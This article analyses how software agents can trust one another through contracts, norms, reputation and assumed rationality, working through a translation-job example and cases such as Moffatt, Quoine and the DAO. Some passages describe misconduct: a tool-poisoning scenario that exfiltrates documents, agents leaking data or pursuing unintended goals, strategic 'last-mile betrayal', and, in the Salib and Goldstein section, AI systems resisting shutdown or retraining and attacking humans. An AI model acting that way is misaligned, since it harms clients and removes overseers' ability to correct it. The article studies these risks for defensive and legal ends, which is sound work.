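# Grounds for trusting software agents: contracts, norms, reputation and assumed rationality

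## What it means to trust a software agent

A software agent is a program that chooses and carries out actions for someone without waiting for approval of each step. Most agents in use today consist of a large language model (LLM), the technology behind chatbots, connected to tools such as a web browser, a mailbox or a payment account. An agent's principal is the person or organisation it acts for. When two agents deal with each other, each one's counterparty is the other agent and its principal. Companies and consumers now use agents to buy goods, answer customers, exchange data and pass work on to other agents, and the counterparty may be a stranger.

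Computer scientists were already asking in the 1990s how one program should decide whether to rely on another, and lawyers, economists and sociologists had studied the same question among people for longer. Work in these fields offers four grounds for trust, or reasons to expect that a counterparty will do what one relies on it to do: a legal contract, a shared norm, a reputation, and the assumption that the counterparty is rational and will not harm its own interests. The strength of each ground depends on the setting in which the agents meet and how the counterparty might fail.

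### A $200 translation job

Suppose a company's agent needs a confidential document translated, such as the draft terms of a takeover, and finds a translation agent in a public directory. The company's agent has no history with the translator and no information about who runs it. The translator charges $200 and must receive the whole document, which is worth far more than the fee.

The buyer runs two risks, a bad translation and a leak of the document. If the translation is bad, the buyer loses the fee and some time, and may face the consequences of a mistranslated clause. The buyer can have someone check a sample before paying, and another translator can redo a failed job. But the buyer may never learn of a leak and cannot repair it. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), written at the Gradient Institute for the Australian government, describes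 this as a general feature of dealings between organisations, because once data has crossed the boundary, the sender cannot take it back or control what the receiving agent does with it. The loss from a leak can also be much larger than the fee. If disclosure would cost the buyer $20,000, a one per cent chance of a leak carries an expected loss of $200, as much as the whole price of the job.

The sociologist Bernard Barber made a similar distinction for doctors and other professionals, whose clients expect both competent work and loyalty to their interests. Marsh (1994), in *Formalising Trust as a Computational Concept*, takes up Barber's observation that clients can usually judge competence by results but often know too little about what the professional is doing to judge loyalty. For example, a fluent translation is evidence of the translator's skill, but the buyer cannot tell from it whether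 the translator kept a copy.

### Reliance, risk and trustworthiness

Marsh wanted a notion of trust that a programmer could build into an agent. In the thesis, one agent's trust in another is a number from −1, complete distrust, up to but not including +1. Marsh excludes +1, which would be blind trust, because blind trust involves no consideration of the other party. A value of zero may mean only that the two have never met, while complete distrust requires evidence. Trust also varies with the task. In Marsh's example, a person may trust their brother to drive them to the airport but not to fly the plane. Similarly, the buyer's agent could trust the translator with a restaurant menu but not with the takeover terms.

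All of this assumes that something can go wrong, and the older definitions that Marsh reviews differ over how serious the possible harm must be. For the psychologist Morton Deutsch, a choice counts as trusting only if the outcome depends on someone else and the possible harm exceeds the possible benefit. The sociologist Niklas Luhmann required only that a bad outcome would make one regret the choice. Marsh does not require the harm to exceed the benefit. Neither do Castelfranchi and Falcone (2000), who hold in *Trust Is Much More than Subjective Probability* that a greater risk calls for more trust but small everyday risks still call for some. Handing over the document meets Deutsch's condition, while paying $200 for a translation may meet only Luhmann's. Trust here means relying on another party for something one wants, at the risk of being let down, so both cases count.

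Opinions divide more sharply over whether trust requires temptation. *Trust in multi-agent systems* (Ramchurn, Huynh and Jennings, 2004) defines trust as a belief that the other party will do what it says, or will reciprocate, when it could gain more by defecting. That fits a market in which sellers can profit from cheating. Castelfranchi and Falcone object that partners with a common goal also trust each other, though neither has a selfish reason to fail the other. Their wider view suits software agents better, since an agent can leak a document by mistake, or because an outsider has taken control of it, without any gain to its principal.

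Trust is a stance that one party takes towards another, and Reid and colleagues distinguish it from trustworthiness, the property that would warrant the stance. Either can easily exist without the other, as when a cautious buyer turns away an honest translator or a careless one hires a thief.

Nor is trust the same as a forecast. A bystander can predict that the translator will deliver on time without depending on it in any way. The economist Oliver Williamson argued that in commerce the word "trust" adds nothing to a calculation of risk. Castelfranchi and Falcone grant him the point if trust is only a probability, and then ask where the probability comes from. Their answer is that it rests mainly on two beliefs, that the other party is able to do the task (competence) and that it will in fact do it (disposition). They write the degree of trust as a product:

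trust = opportunity × ability × willingness

Each factor is the strength, between 0 and 1, of a belief about the other party, and the formula treats the factors as independent. For an LLM agent, "willingness" can simply mean what the program tends to do. Suppose circumstances are favourable, so opportunity is 1. A translator with ability 0.96 and willingness 0.75 then scores 0.72, as does one with ability 0.75 and willingness 0.96. The buyer should hire a proofreader for the less able translator and keep the document away from the less willing one, but the score does not distinguish between them. Castelfranchi and Falcone also allow for a limit on acceptable damage, so an agent may refuse a deal if failure would cause intolerable harm, however unlikely the failure and however large the gain.

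According to Castelfranchi and Falcone, the safer the environment, the less one needs to trust the contractor. If the translation agent can run only on a machine that the buyer controls, with no outgoing connection, a disloyal translator can do little harm. But the buyer must then trust whoever built the machine. Ramchurn and colleagues make a related distinction between individual-level trust, which is one agent's beliefs about another's honesty, and system-level trust, which comes from rules that force participants to behave well. A mechanism can deserve trust on one point and not on another. In an ordinary ascending auction, bidders call out their bids in public, so the auctioneer cannot tamper with them, but the rules do not make bidders reveal what the goods are worth to them.

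### Open ecosystems

In an open ecosystem, agents working for unrelated principals can enter, do business and leave without needing a common authority to admit them. Ramchurn and colleagues pointed out two decades ago that such agents serve owners with different aims, that nobody has full information about anyone else, and that a seller can deliver poor goods, leave as soon as the buyer has paid, and return under a new identity.

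Reid and colleagues sort deployments into three tiers, according to the minimum of common governance that binds any two agents in them.

| Tier | Who governs | Basis of trust | The translation job in this tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singular governance | One organisation runs every agent | Provenance: the organisation knows its agents directly | The company uses its own translation agent |
| Federated governance | Several organisations accept a shared set of rules | Mediation: the shared framework binds the principals | The company hires through a marketplace with binding terms and a dispute process |
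| Open environment | No central authority; some participants may adopt common standards | Verification, or no trust at all | The company hires a stranger from a public directory |

An organisation enters a tier by deciding to deploy an agent there, not by acquiring a more capable one. For the open tier, Reid and colleagues advise designing an agent as though any counterparty may be hostile, even if it first appears cooperative. This is stricter than Marsh's neutral trust value of zero for a stranger, but it is a precaution and doesn't require believing anything about the particular translator.

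Software agents can now find and work with unfamiliar agents more easily than they can judge whether to trust them. Anthropic's Model Context Protocol standardises how agents connect to tools, and Google's Agent-to-Agent protocol lets agents find one another, exchange messages and hand over tasks. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026), a study of a blockchain-based system for agents, points out that such protocols handle communication but do not establish whether an agent can be trusted.

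Agents already work under these conditions. OpenClaw, an open-source agent framework that appeared in January 2026, lets users create agents that check in to flights and deal with customer-service systems on the open web, without a prior list of acceptable counterparties. Microsoft Scout builds on the same technology and adds security controls for companies. In the AI Village, an experiment that the organisation Sage has run for more than a year, agents have entered themselves in public agent registries and published files that help outside agents find them. Mastercard's Agent Pay, which reached Australia in January 2026, is a mixed case because the merchant and the banks can each recognise that an agent made the purchase, so a framework covers the payment even if none covers the rest of the deal.

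Most businesses remain more cautious. Reid and colleagues found in consultations with industry that, in mid-2026, firms mostly used agents internally or gave customer-facing agents narrow tasks and strict limits. Consumers can adopt broader agents without a risk department's approval, and those agents have begun to appear as "customers" of the firms' own services.

### Four grounds in order

The four grounds can be ordered by how much the two sides must share before they deal. A contract needs a legal system that covers both of them, a norm needs a common community, and a reputation needs a common record. Assumed rationality needs none of these. A buyer who finds one ground missing can fall back on the next. This order is a way to arrange the field, not an established theory. Other writers divide the field differently. Hu and Rong, for instance, use six types in their 2025 comparison of agent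 protocols, which Reid and colleagues cite.

A buyer who relies on a **contract** must believe that a person or company is answerable for the translation agent and that a court or arbitrator could make that party pay for breaking the terms. *The Agent Economy* (2026) objects that nobody can shame, imprison or meaningfully fine an agent. That is true of the program, but its principal can still lose money in court. A contract is no longer a ground for trust when the buyer cannot find the principal, or when a claim would cost more to pursue than it could recover. Few people would sue over a bad $200 translation, but they might well sue over the leak if they could prove where it came from.

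A **norm** is a shared expectation of how agents ought to behave, upheld by approval, disapproval or sanction. Translators, for example, may keep a client's papers private even where no contract clause requires it. A buyer who relies on this norm must believe that the translation agent recognises it and will follow it even when a breach would be convenient. *Trust and Norms for Interaction* (Luck, Munroe and colleagues, 2004) separates these two steps: an agent first adopts a norm, acknowledging that it applies, and later decides whether to comply. It may still break a norm it has adopted if the norm conflicts with its own goals. Norms fail between parties who share no community, and wherever breaches go unnoticed.

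A buyer who relies on **reputation** judges the translator by what others report of its past conduct, often as a score. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) distinguishes this public history from trust, which it defines as a private threshold that the delegating party sets for each task, so an agent with an excellent record may still fall short for a high-stakes job. The buyer must believe that the reports are honest and concern the same agent, and that past conduct is a guide to future conduct. This last belief is less reliable for LLM agents than for older software. *Agentifying Agentic AI* (Dignum and Dignum, 2025) gives the example of an agent that books sensible flights to a conference on one occasion and, on the next, books a return flight on the morning of the last day because it is on sale. Reputation also cannot reflect conduct that nobody observes, such as a leak that customers never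 discover.

A buyer relies on **assumed rationality** when there are no enforceable terms, shared norms or record to consult. The buyer reasons that the translator's principal wants future income and that cheating would put this at risk, so the agent will deal honestly. This reasoning holds only if the agent responds to incentives and honesty is more profitable than betrayal. Honesty may well be more profitable when only the $200 fee is at stake, but the reasoning fails once the document is worth more to the translator than everything the translator would lose by selling it.

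Real dealings combine these grounds. A buyer on a marketplace accepts the platform's terms, checks the seller's rating, counts on the seller wanting repeat business and expects ordinary commercial manners. The grounds also support one another, since a public record gives a rational seller something to lose, and buyers learn from norms which conduct is worth reporting. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* examines a system that scales its safeguards to the value at risk, from customer feedback for small tasks up to deposits and technical proof for large ones. In the translation job, the value at risk is that of the document, but a system that considered only the $200 fee would assign the deal the lowest level of protection.

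### Strategic, misaligned and compromised agents

A counterparty can let the buyer down in three ways. A **strategic agent** responds to incentives and cheats whenever it would gain by doing so. It might translate fifty brochures faithfully, collect good reviews, and then sell the takeover terms to a competitor. Reid and colleagues call this pattern of building trust and defecting when the stakes are high "last-mile betrayal". Such an agent may still be obedient, since its principal may have planned the theft.

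A **misaligned agent** pursues a goal that its principal did not intend. Dignum and Dignum describe an agent told to make an appointment with a particular person. When that person is unavailable, the agent books a meeting with someone else, as though any appointment would do. A translation agent told to be quick and accurate could fail the same way by posting difficult passages of a customer's document on a public forum to get help, which would anger the customer when its principal wanted customers to be satisfied.

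A **compromised agent** is one that an outsider steers, for example through instructions hidden in data that the agent reads. Reid and colleagues describe a scenario in which many agents connect to a popular public server that offers tools, including a translation service. An attacker slips a routine-looking update into one of the tools. The tool still returns the data that agents expect, but its responses now also contain an instruction to forward a copy of the calling agent's working material to an address the attacker chose. If the translator in the example relied on that server, the attacker could receive the document even though the buyer got an excellent translation.

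These differences determine which remedies can work. Luck and colleagues note that a punishment or reward influences an agent's decision only if it affects one of the agent's own goals. Penalties can therefore deter a strategic agent from selling the document, provided the loss from being caught, multiplied by the chance of being caught, exceeds the gain from the sale. A fine may have no such effect on the misaligned translator, because avoiding fines may not be one of its goals, and its principal never wanted the leak. The attacker behind a compromised agent has no contract with the buyer and no stake in the translator's reputation. Penalties can still help indirectly by giving principals a reason to test and secure their agents before taking on work, but only if the principals are able to find the fault.

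The buyer will rarely know in advance which kind of agent it is dealing with. An agent with fifty good reviews could be a strategic one waiting for a valuable document, a misaligned one that has not yet been given a difficult passage, or an honest one whose tools an attacker will later alter.

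## Legal contracts: who is bound, and where the terms stop

A buyer that cannot tell what kind of agent it is dealing with may still trade if a contract makes cheating unprofitable. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026), a law review article, illustrates this with a simple sale. In each cell below, the first number is the buyer's payoff and the second is the seller's.

| | Seller delivers | Seller does not deliver |
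|---|---|---|
| No contract: buyer pays | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| No contract: buyer does not pay | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |
| Contract: buyer pays | 3, 3 | 2, 2 |
| Contract: buyer does not pay | 2, 2 | 1, 1 |

Without a contract, each side does better by cheating, whatever the other does, so both end up with a payoff of 1. With a contract, the victim can sue and a court makes the cheater pay, which leaves each side with 2 after the costs of the lawsuit. Both sides now do best by keeping the agreement, so each gets 3.

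The lower half of the table assumes that the court always provides a remedy. Suppose instead that a cheated buyer obtains one with probability p. A seller who takes the money and delivers nothing then expects 2p + 5(1 − p), or 5 − 3p, against 3 for delivering. Cheating pays whenever p is below two-thirds. For the remedy to arrive, five things must all be true:

1. The contract binds an identifiable person or company.
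2. Its terms cover what went wrong.
3. The victim can prove the breach.
4. A court or arbitrator can reach the party in breach.
5. That party can pay.

If each of these five conditions held 90 per cent of the time, independently of the others, all five would hold together only 59 per cent of the time, and a purely self-interested seller would cheat. The payoffs are invented, but a real contract can also look sound on every point and still be too weak to deter cheating.

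### Whose contract it is

The company's agent and the translation agent could agree on a price and terms in seconds, with no human reading them. The Model Law on Automated Contracting was written for such cases. UNCITRAL, the United Nations body that works to harmonise commercial law across borders, adopted it in July 2024 and later published the text with a guide for legislators (UNCITRAL, 2025). The model law is a template and binds nobody until a country enacts it. Under article 5, a contract does not lose its legal force merely because no human reviewed the steps that formed it.

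Article 7 determines whose contract it is. If the parties have agreed on a procedure for attributing their systems' acts, for instance by accepting a marketplace's rules, that procedure governs. Otherwise an act is attributed to the person who uses the system for that purpose. A court might consider who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited. Supplying the software as a service does not automatically make a company that person, so if a translation bureau rents its agent from an AI company, the buyer's contract would normally be with the bureau. The bureau cannot disown an act only because it was unexpected. UNCITRAL bases these rules on the view that automated systems are tools without a will or legal personality of their own. Once an act is attributed to a person, ordinary contract law determines what that person owes.

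The United States reaches a similar result through the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every state has adopted. Under section 7, as quoted by the law firm Proskauer, a contract cannot be denied legal effect solely because an electronic record was used to form it. The act applies only to parties who have each agreed to deal electronically. The Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout* concludes from section 14, which covers electronic agents, that AI agents can probably bind their users without human review, even when both sides use agents. It notes, though, that individuals may be able to cancel a transaction if they had no opportunity to prevent or correct an error.

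Principals have nonetheless tried to disown their software. In November 2022, after a grandmother's death, Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's chatbot about bereavement fares. The chatbot answered that passengers could claim the discount up to 90 days after the airline issued the ticket. But the airline did not accept claims after travel, and it argued that it was not liable for what its chatbot said. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims, called this "a remarkable submission" in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) and ordered the airline to pay C$812.02, including C$650.88 in damages. The tribunal based its decision on negligent misrepresentation, the tort of making careless false statements, so Moffatt did not need to show that the chatbot's answer was a term of the ticket. The decision is good authority for holding a firm to what its software tells customers, but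 it leaves open whether a chatbot can change a contract.

Amazon sued Perplexity, whose Comet assistant shops on Amazon for its users, under federal and Californian anti-hacking statutes. In August 2026, a US appeals court took the view that the user, not Perplexity, had "accessed" Amazon's computers, according to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026). Cooley and another law firm, Ballard Spahr (2026), report that the court left contract and tort claims open, so it did not decide who pays when a shopping agent breaks a promise. Forkast's *The 9th Circuit’s Browser Analogy Leaves a Liability Vacuum* therefore goes too far in taking the ruling to mean that users are responsible for whatever their agents do.

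When two programs make a contract with nobody watching, a court may also have to decide what the parties knew. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange in Singapore, and B2C2 traded on it with its own software. In April 2017 Quoine changed some passwords but failed to update the program that supplied most of the orders on its exchange. As orders ran low, the exchange began automatically closing some customers' loan-funded positions at the best price available. B2C2's director had programmed a fallback price of 10 bitcoin per ether for when the market had too few orders. Thirteen trades went through at or just below that price, about 250 times the going rate. Quoine cancelled them the next day, and B2C2 sued.

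In *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), a majority of the Singapore Court of Appeal rejected Quoine's argument that the trades were void because the customers on the other side had bought by mistake. A one-sided mistake can undo a contract only if the other party knew of it or, in some cases, should have known and behaved unconscionably. Since no person at B2C2 had made the trades, the court examined what its programmer knew from when he wrote the software until the trades took place. It asked whether he had known, or should have known, that only a mistaken party would accept the price, and had meant to take advantage. The court found no such knowledge.

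This method suits deterministic programs, which always give the same output for the same input. An LLM agent can quote a price that nobody chose in advance, and its programmer's intentions may reveal little about that price. The Model Law covers both kinds of system and offers countries an optional article 8, under which a party cannot rely on an act of the other side's system if the other side could not reasonably have expected the act and the first party knew, or should have known, that it was unexpected. If the translation agent offered to do the job for two cents, the buyer probably could not hold the bureau to that price.

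Article 8 also applies when an outsider has interfered with the system, and according to UNCITRAL a party could use it to resist some claims for breach. A bureau whose compromised agent sent the takeover terms to an attacker might argue that it did not expect the transmission and that any buyer would know this. The buyer could reply that the bureau should have expected hidden instructions because they are a familiar risk. The parties may agree that the article will not apply, so a careful buyer would have the bureau accept this risk in writing.

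### Gaps in the terms

Economists call a contract incomplete if it does not specify what each side must do in every possible circumstance. All real contracts are incomplete, because people cannot foresee everything, drafting takes time, and some promises concern matters that no court could check. For example, a translation contract might require an accurate text by Friday and forbid disclosure to third parties. It could still leave open whether the agent may send passages to the company that hosts its language model, or keep the document in memory for later jobs.

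Legislatures and courts fill many gaps with default rules, such as a reasonable price where the parties named none. A court may also imply a term that nobody wrote, within limits. In Singapore, it can do so only if the parties never thought of the issue. Quoine asked the Singapore Court of Appeal to imply a right to reverse trades that a system error had caused at abnormal prices. The court refused because Quoine's own terms made a filled order irreversible, which left no gap. Four weeks before the trades, Quoine had posted a risk statement warning that it might cancel trades made at an "aberrant value". The court held that this warning never became part of the contract, since Quoine had not alerted users to any change in the terms. A buyer that publishes its confidentiality rules on a web page without pointing them out to the translator risks the same result.

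*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018), by the computer scientist Dylan Hadfield-Menell and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield, applies this idea to AI by comparing the goal a designer gives an AI system to an incomplete contract. In one example, a robot earns a reward for carrying boxes across a room, and a vase later appears in its path. The reward doesn't depend on the vase, so the robot knocks it over. A human mover would walk around it, even if the employment contract never mentioned vases, because law and custom supply the missing term and the mover understands them. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that AI systems will need some way to take such outside expectations into account.

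The translation job therefore involves two incomplete agreements: the contract between the buyer and the bureau, and the instructions the bureau gives its agent. A court can fill gaps in the contract, but only after something has gone wrong, while the agent must fill gaps in its instructions as it works. If the agent posts a difficult passage on a public forum, a court may later find that the contract forbade this, but the passage will already be public.

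Better drafting can leave fewer gaps. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) contains standard terms for businesses whose systems make contracts automatically. The European Law Institute has not adopted this May 2026 working draft, but in 2025 it adopted rules on digital assistants that make contracts for consumers.

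In a dispute like Quoine's, a court can order one side to return the bitcoin or pay its value, but once a competitor has read the terms of a takeover, no contract or court order can make them secret again. A confidentiality clause gives the buyer a claim for damages and perhaps an order against further use of the document. The contract could also fix a sum payable for any leak, so that the buyer would not have to prove its loss, although many common-law courts refuse to enforce a sum out of all proportion to the interest it protects. The buyer would still have to discover the leak and trace it to the translator.

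### Proving a breach

Moffatt's evidence included a screenshot of the chatbot's answer, and Air Canada admitted the wording was misleading. The airline tried to rely on its contract terms but did not produce them, so the Civil Resolution Tribunal rejected that defence. It also accepted Moffatt's figure for the bereavement fare, reasoning that the airline would have supplied a different figure if it had one. A claimant with enough evidence for an initial case can therefore win without access to the other side's records.

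The company whose takeover terms leak may have no such evidence. Its staff, bankers and lawyers also had the document, so a competitor's knowledge of the price does not show who revealed it. The best evidence would probably be the translation agent's logs, which the bureau controls. The company can demand a contractual right to inspect them, but a strategic bureau may falsify its logs, and a compromised agent may have sent the document through an outside tool that kept no record. UNCITRAL lists operation logs among the information that other laws might require a party to disclose, and acknowledges that the parties may be unable to obtain such information when a third party runs the system.

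A bad translation is much easier to prove. The buyer has the original, the translation and the agreed terms, and an expert can compare them. A contract for the translation job therefore protects the buyer best against a bad translation, the smaller of the two losses.

### Finding a defendant who can pay

The rule that attributes an agent's acts to its user does not help a buyer who cannot find the user. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) contrasts ordinary businesses, which may face lawsuits and exclusion from platforms, with agents whose online identity leads to no verified principal. The Model Law does not require users to disclose their identity, although it preserves any other law that does. An entry in an agent registry helps the buyer only if it leads to a real person or company.

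Even when the principal is known, pursuing a claim may be impractical. Moffatt brought a case against a large airline in a small-claims tribunal. The airline took part, yet the decision still came 15 months after Moffatt booked the first flight. Few buyers would pursue a $200 claim for that long, especially against a firm on another continent. For a $20,000 leak, an arbitration clause would help, since most countries have agreed under the New York Convention of 1958 to enforce foreign arbitration awards.

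The defendant must also have enough to lose. In 1986 the economist Steven Shavell analysed what he called the judgment-proof problem, in which a party whose assets are worth less than the harm it might cause has too little reason to be careful, because it cannot lose more than it owns.

Suppose a leak would cost the buyer $20,000. The bureau could reduce the chance of a leak from 1% to zero by processing each document in isolation, which costs $100 per job. If the bureau had to pay for any leak in full, isolation would save it 1% × $20,000 = $200 in expected liability, so it would spend the $100. But if the bureau owns only $5,000, isolation saves it just 1% × $5,000 = $50, so it does better to take the risk. It would need at least $10,000 in assets for isolation to pay for itself. In practice, some leaks go undiscovered and some claims fail, so the incentive is weaker still. A bureau with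 too few assets also has little reason to insure against losses it would never have to pay.

The same limit affects deliberate cheating. If a competitor offers $8,000 for the document and the bureau can move the money out of reach, the bureau gains $3,000 even if a court later takes everything else it has. A principal can create this situation by running its agent through a company with few assets. Buyers can respond by insisting on insurance, a guarantee from a parent company or a stake. They should also read the supplier's standard terms, because even a wealthy supplier may have excluded its liability. Quoine's terms, for example, disclaimed responsibility for any loss users suffered through using its exchange.

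### Contracts written as code

If courts are slow and principals are hard to find, the parties can try to make performance automatic. One way is to use a smart contract, a program on a blockchain (a shared public ledger) that holds money and releases it when set conditions are met. Under article 6 of the Model Law, a contract is not invalid merely because its terms are in computer code. Often, though, the code only carries out an agreement whose terms are written elsewhere.

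For agents that hire other agents, Crapis, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *ERC-8183*, propose a standard form of escrow, in which a neutral holder keeps the payment until the work is done. Their draft is written for the Ethereum blockchain. A job runs as follows:

1. The client creates a job with a description and a deadline, and names an evaluator. It can name the provider then or later.
2. Once they have settled the price, the client pays it into the smart contract.
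3. The provider does the work and submits a reference to it, such as a digital fingerprint of the translated file.
4. The evaluator either marks the job complete, which releases the money to the provider minus any fees, or rejects it, which refunds the client.
5. If the deadline passes before the evaluator decides, anyone can trigger a refund to the client.

With the $200 in escrow, the provider cannot take the money and disappear, and the client cannot withdraw it on its own while the provider is working. Because the money is already there, neither side needs to know who the other is, sue anyone or worry about the other's assets.

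The outcome then depends on the evaluator. Crapis and colleagues acknowledge that a malicious evaluator can approve or reject work arbitrarily, and their draft provides no appeal. The client may act as evaluator itself, in which case it could read the finished translation, reject it and recover its $200. A contributor to the online discussion of *ERC-8183* described the opposite case, in which a provider secretly controls the evaluator's address. The provider collects the money and the client receives nothing, but the record looks like that of any successful job. For valuable jobs, Crapis and colleagues recommend evaluators with a reputation or a stake, so the client needs a further ground for trusting the evaluator.

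A program can act as evaluator when correctness can be checked mechanically, as with a mathematical proof. It is harder for a program to judge whether a translated clause has the right legal meaning. The escrow also does not keep the document confidential. An honest evaluator could approve an excellent translation and release the $200 while the translator was selling the takeover terms.

Code can also fail to express what its programmers meant. The DAO was an investment fund that ran as a smart contract on Ethereum and raised about $150 million in the spring of 2016. Its published terms gave the code priority over any description of it. Investors could withdraw their money through a function that paid them first and reduced their balance afterwards. On 17 June an attacker used a program that called the function again each time it received a payment, before the balance had changed, and drained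 about 3.6 million ether, then worth roughly $50 million.

A letter published in the attacker's name claimed the money as a legitimate reward because the code had allowed the withdrawals. If the code was the whole contract, it is hard to identify a breach. Most of Ethereum's users disagreed and in July adopted a revised ledger that moved the money to where investors could recover it. A minority kept the original ledger, which continues as Ethereum Classic. In Quoine's case the programs had also done what they were written to do, but the court, unlike most of Ethereum's users, let the result stand. In both disputes people outside the code had to decide whether its output should count. A buyer who loses $200 in escrow cannot expect Ethereum's users to make the exception they made for a $50 million loss.

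To guard against The DAO's error, Crapis and colleagues require protection against repeated calls, and their sample code marks a job as complete before it sends any money. Their draft's written rules also require the client to state the expected price when paying, so that nobody can change it at the last moment. But the sample code omits this check and lets the provider set the price, so a provider could raise it just before payment, up to the amount the client had authorised the program to withdraw.

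Other designs attach legal terms to the code. Muttoni and Zhao (2025), in *Agent TCP/IP*, propose that agents license data to one another through blockchain tokens, with fields for the governing law and the method of resolving disputes. They describe this as creating legal personhood for agents. But only a legal system can decide who may sue and be sued, and if a token identifies its issuer only by a blockchain address, the buyer cannot tell from the token whom to sue.

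### Contract rights for AI systems

Salib and Goldstein want legislatures to give future AI systems the right to make contracts, own property and bring tort claims, as corporations already can. They aim to prevent violent conflict between humans and artificial general intelligence, meaning systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. They assume that such systems will reason strategically, have goals that conflict with human goals, and have at least moderate power to act in the world.

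Under present law, an AI company may switch off or retrain a system that pursues the wrong goals. A strategic system would expect this and have a reason to resist, and humans who expected resistance would have a reason to attack first. In Salib and Goldstein's model, each side gets a payoff of 3,000 if neither attacks and 1,000 if both do. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. Attacking is therefore better whatever the other side does. The threat of legal penalties adds little, because a system that already expects to be switched off is judgment-proof in an extreme sense.

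A treaty between people and an AI system not to attack each other would be unenforceable, since a successful attack might leave no court in which to sue. But a court could enforce a small trade, such as an AI system designing a vaccine in return for computing time. In the model, each such trade is worth 3 to each side, as in the table of payoffs from a sale. After 1,667 trades, each side has gained more than the 5,000 it could have won by attacking, and it can keep trading. Property rights let the system keep what it earns, and tort rights stop people from threatening to destroy it when they bargain.

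In the model, contract rights make peace possible but don't guarantee it. A side that expects to be attacked still gets 1,000 by attacking and nothing by trading, so mutual attack remains a stable outcome and each side must trust the other not to strike first. Peace also depends on patience. Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting, the tendency to value later gains less, and say that including it would generally just increase the number of trades required. But if each trade is worth 0.1 per cent less than the one before, even an endless series is worth only 3 ÷ 0.001 = 3,000, less than a side would gain by attacking a peaceful partner. Trade would have to be very frequent, or more valuable than the model assumes, to keep the peace.

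The main objection is that humans may eventually have nothing to offer. Salib and Goldstein concede that contract rights would then provide no safety, but reply that comparative advantage could keep people trading for a long time. Suppose an AI system can earn $1,000 an hour designing drugs and can check a translation in one hour, while a person needs five. Doing the check would cost the system $1,000 in lost earnings, so it gains by paying the person anything less than that. The argument weakens if the system can run another copy of itself for $2 an hour. It would then pay the person no more than $2 for the whole job, so trade could continue without providing a living.

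Opponents also fear that rights would make dangerous systems harder to switch off, and a right to sue over deliberate destruction could well have that effect unless the law made exceptions.

A contract with the agent itself might protect the buyer of a translation less than one with the bureau. The buyer could sue the agent but recover only what the agent owned. Unless the law also kept the bureau liable, the bureau could protect its own assets from the buyer by assigning its riskiest jobs to an agent with $500 in its account.

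## Shared norms: when unwritten expectations hold

Even a careful contract leaves out much of what a buyer counts on. Few buyers would think to forbid a translator of takeover documents from phoning the target company to ask what a clause means, because they assume any professional would know not to. If the translator is a stranger's software agent, the buyer needs some reason to make the same assumption.

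### What makes a rule a norm

In *The Rules We Live By* (2005), the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri defines a social norm by what people know, prefer and expect of one another. A rule is a social norm in a population if enough of its members meet two conditions:

1. They know the rule and the kind of situation it applies to.
2. They prefer to follow it, provided they believe that enough others follow it and that enough others expect the same of them.

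Some people follow a norm only if they also believe that others might punish a breach or reward compliance. For the rest, the expectation is enough, so a norm can exist without sanctions. In both cases, the preference for following the norm depends on what people expect others to do. A translator that follows a social norm of keeping secrets may stop once it believes that its competitors have stopped. A buyer would be safer with a translator that follows a moral rule of its own and would keep secrets even if every other translator sold them.

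Conventions, like social norms, depend on what others do, but nobody is tempted to break a convention. A driver gains nothing by keeping left where everyone else keeps right. Following a social norm can require a sacrifice, such as turning down $8,000 from a competitor who wants the takeover terms.

| Kind of rule | Example in the translation job | Why the translator follows it |
|---|---|---|
| Convention | Deliver the text in the file format that other agents use | Other agents could not read anything else |
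| Social norm | Keep the client's papers private although no clause requires it | Other translators do so, and clients expect it |
| Contract term | Deliver by Friday | A court could make the bureau pay |
| Hard-coded rule | Send no data out of a machine with no outgoing connection | It has no way to do otherwise |

In the sale without a contract, each side did better by cheating, whatever the other did. Bicchieri argues that a norm changes how the parties rank the outcomes. A norm-follower most prefers that both sides be honest, followed by both cheating, cheating an honest partner, and being honest but getting cheated. If these outcomes have illustrative values of 4, 3, 2 and 1, and the other side is honest with probability q, then honesty is worth 4q + (1 − q), or 1 + 3q, and cheating is worth 2q + 3(1 − q), or 3 − q. The norm-follower does better by being honest only if q is above one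 half. Two agents that are strangers may therefore cheat even though both would prefer an honest deal, because neither expects honesty from the other.

### Preventing a violation or punishing it

Since the 1990s, researchers have tried to build norms into multi-agent systems, in which many programs interact. *Regulated MAS*, by Noriega, Chopra and colleagues, distinguishes regimentation, where the system makes violations impossible, from regulation, where agents can still break a rule but the system gives them reasons not to.

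Balke, da Costa Pereira and colleagues (2013), in a chapter of *Normative Multi-Agent Systems*, illustrate regimentation with a station gate that opens only for a valid ticket. The escrow described earlier works the same way, since the client cannot withdraw the $200 while the provider is working. A gate can block an action, but it cannot make someone fulfil an obligation to act, such as a translator's obligation to produce a good translation. Noriega and colleagues add that a system can regiment only what happens inside it. A bank's software can stop an account from going overdrawn, but it cannot stop a customer from writing a cheque for more than the account holds.

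Preventing an agent from violating norms requires full control over it, according to Vázquez-Salceda, Aldewereld and Dignum in *Norms in Multiagent Systems*. Without that control, a system has to detect violations and react to them. In an open ecosystem, nobody controls a stranger's agent, although a buyer can still restrict what the agent receives and where it runs.

Aldewereld, Dignum and colleagues, in *Operationalisation of Norms for Electronic Institutions*, write punishable rules in a form that a program can apply. They work with online institutions, such as auction houses, in which agents trade by exchanging messages of set kinds. One of their rules obliges a buyer who has won an item to pay for it. With a deadline and a repair added, and a sanction taken from their rule against smoking, the full norm has five parts:

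- **Obligation:** OBLIGED (buyer DO pay(price, seller) BEFORE deadline) IF won(item, price)
- **Violation condition:** won(item, price) AND NOT (pay(price, seller) BEFORE deadline)
- **Detection:** once the deadline has passed, the auction house searches its messages for the payment
- **Sanction:** decrement(credit, 50), which takes 50 from the buyer's credit
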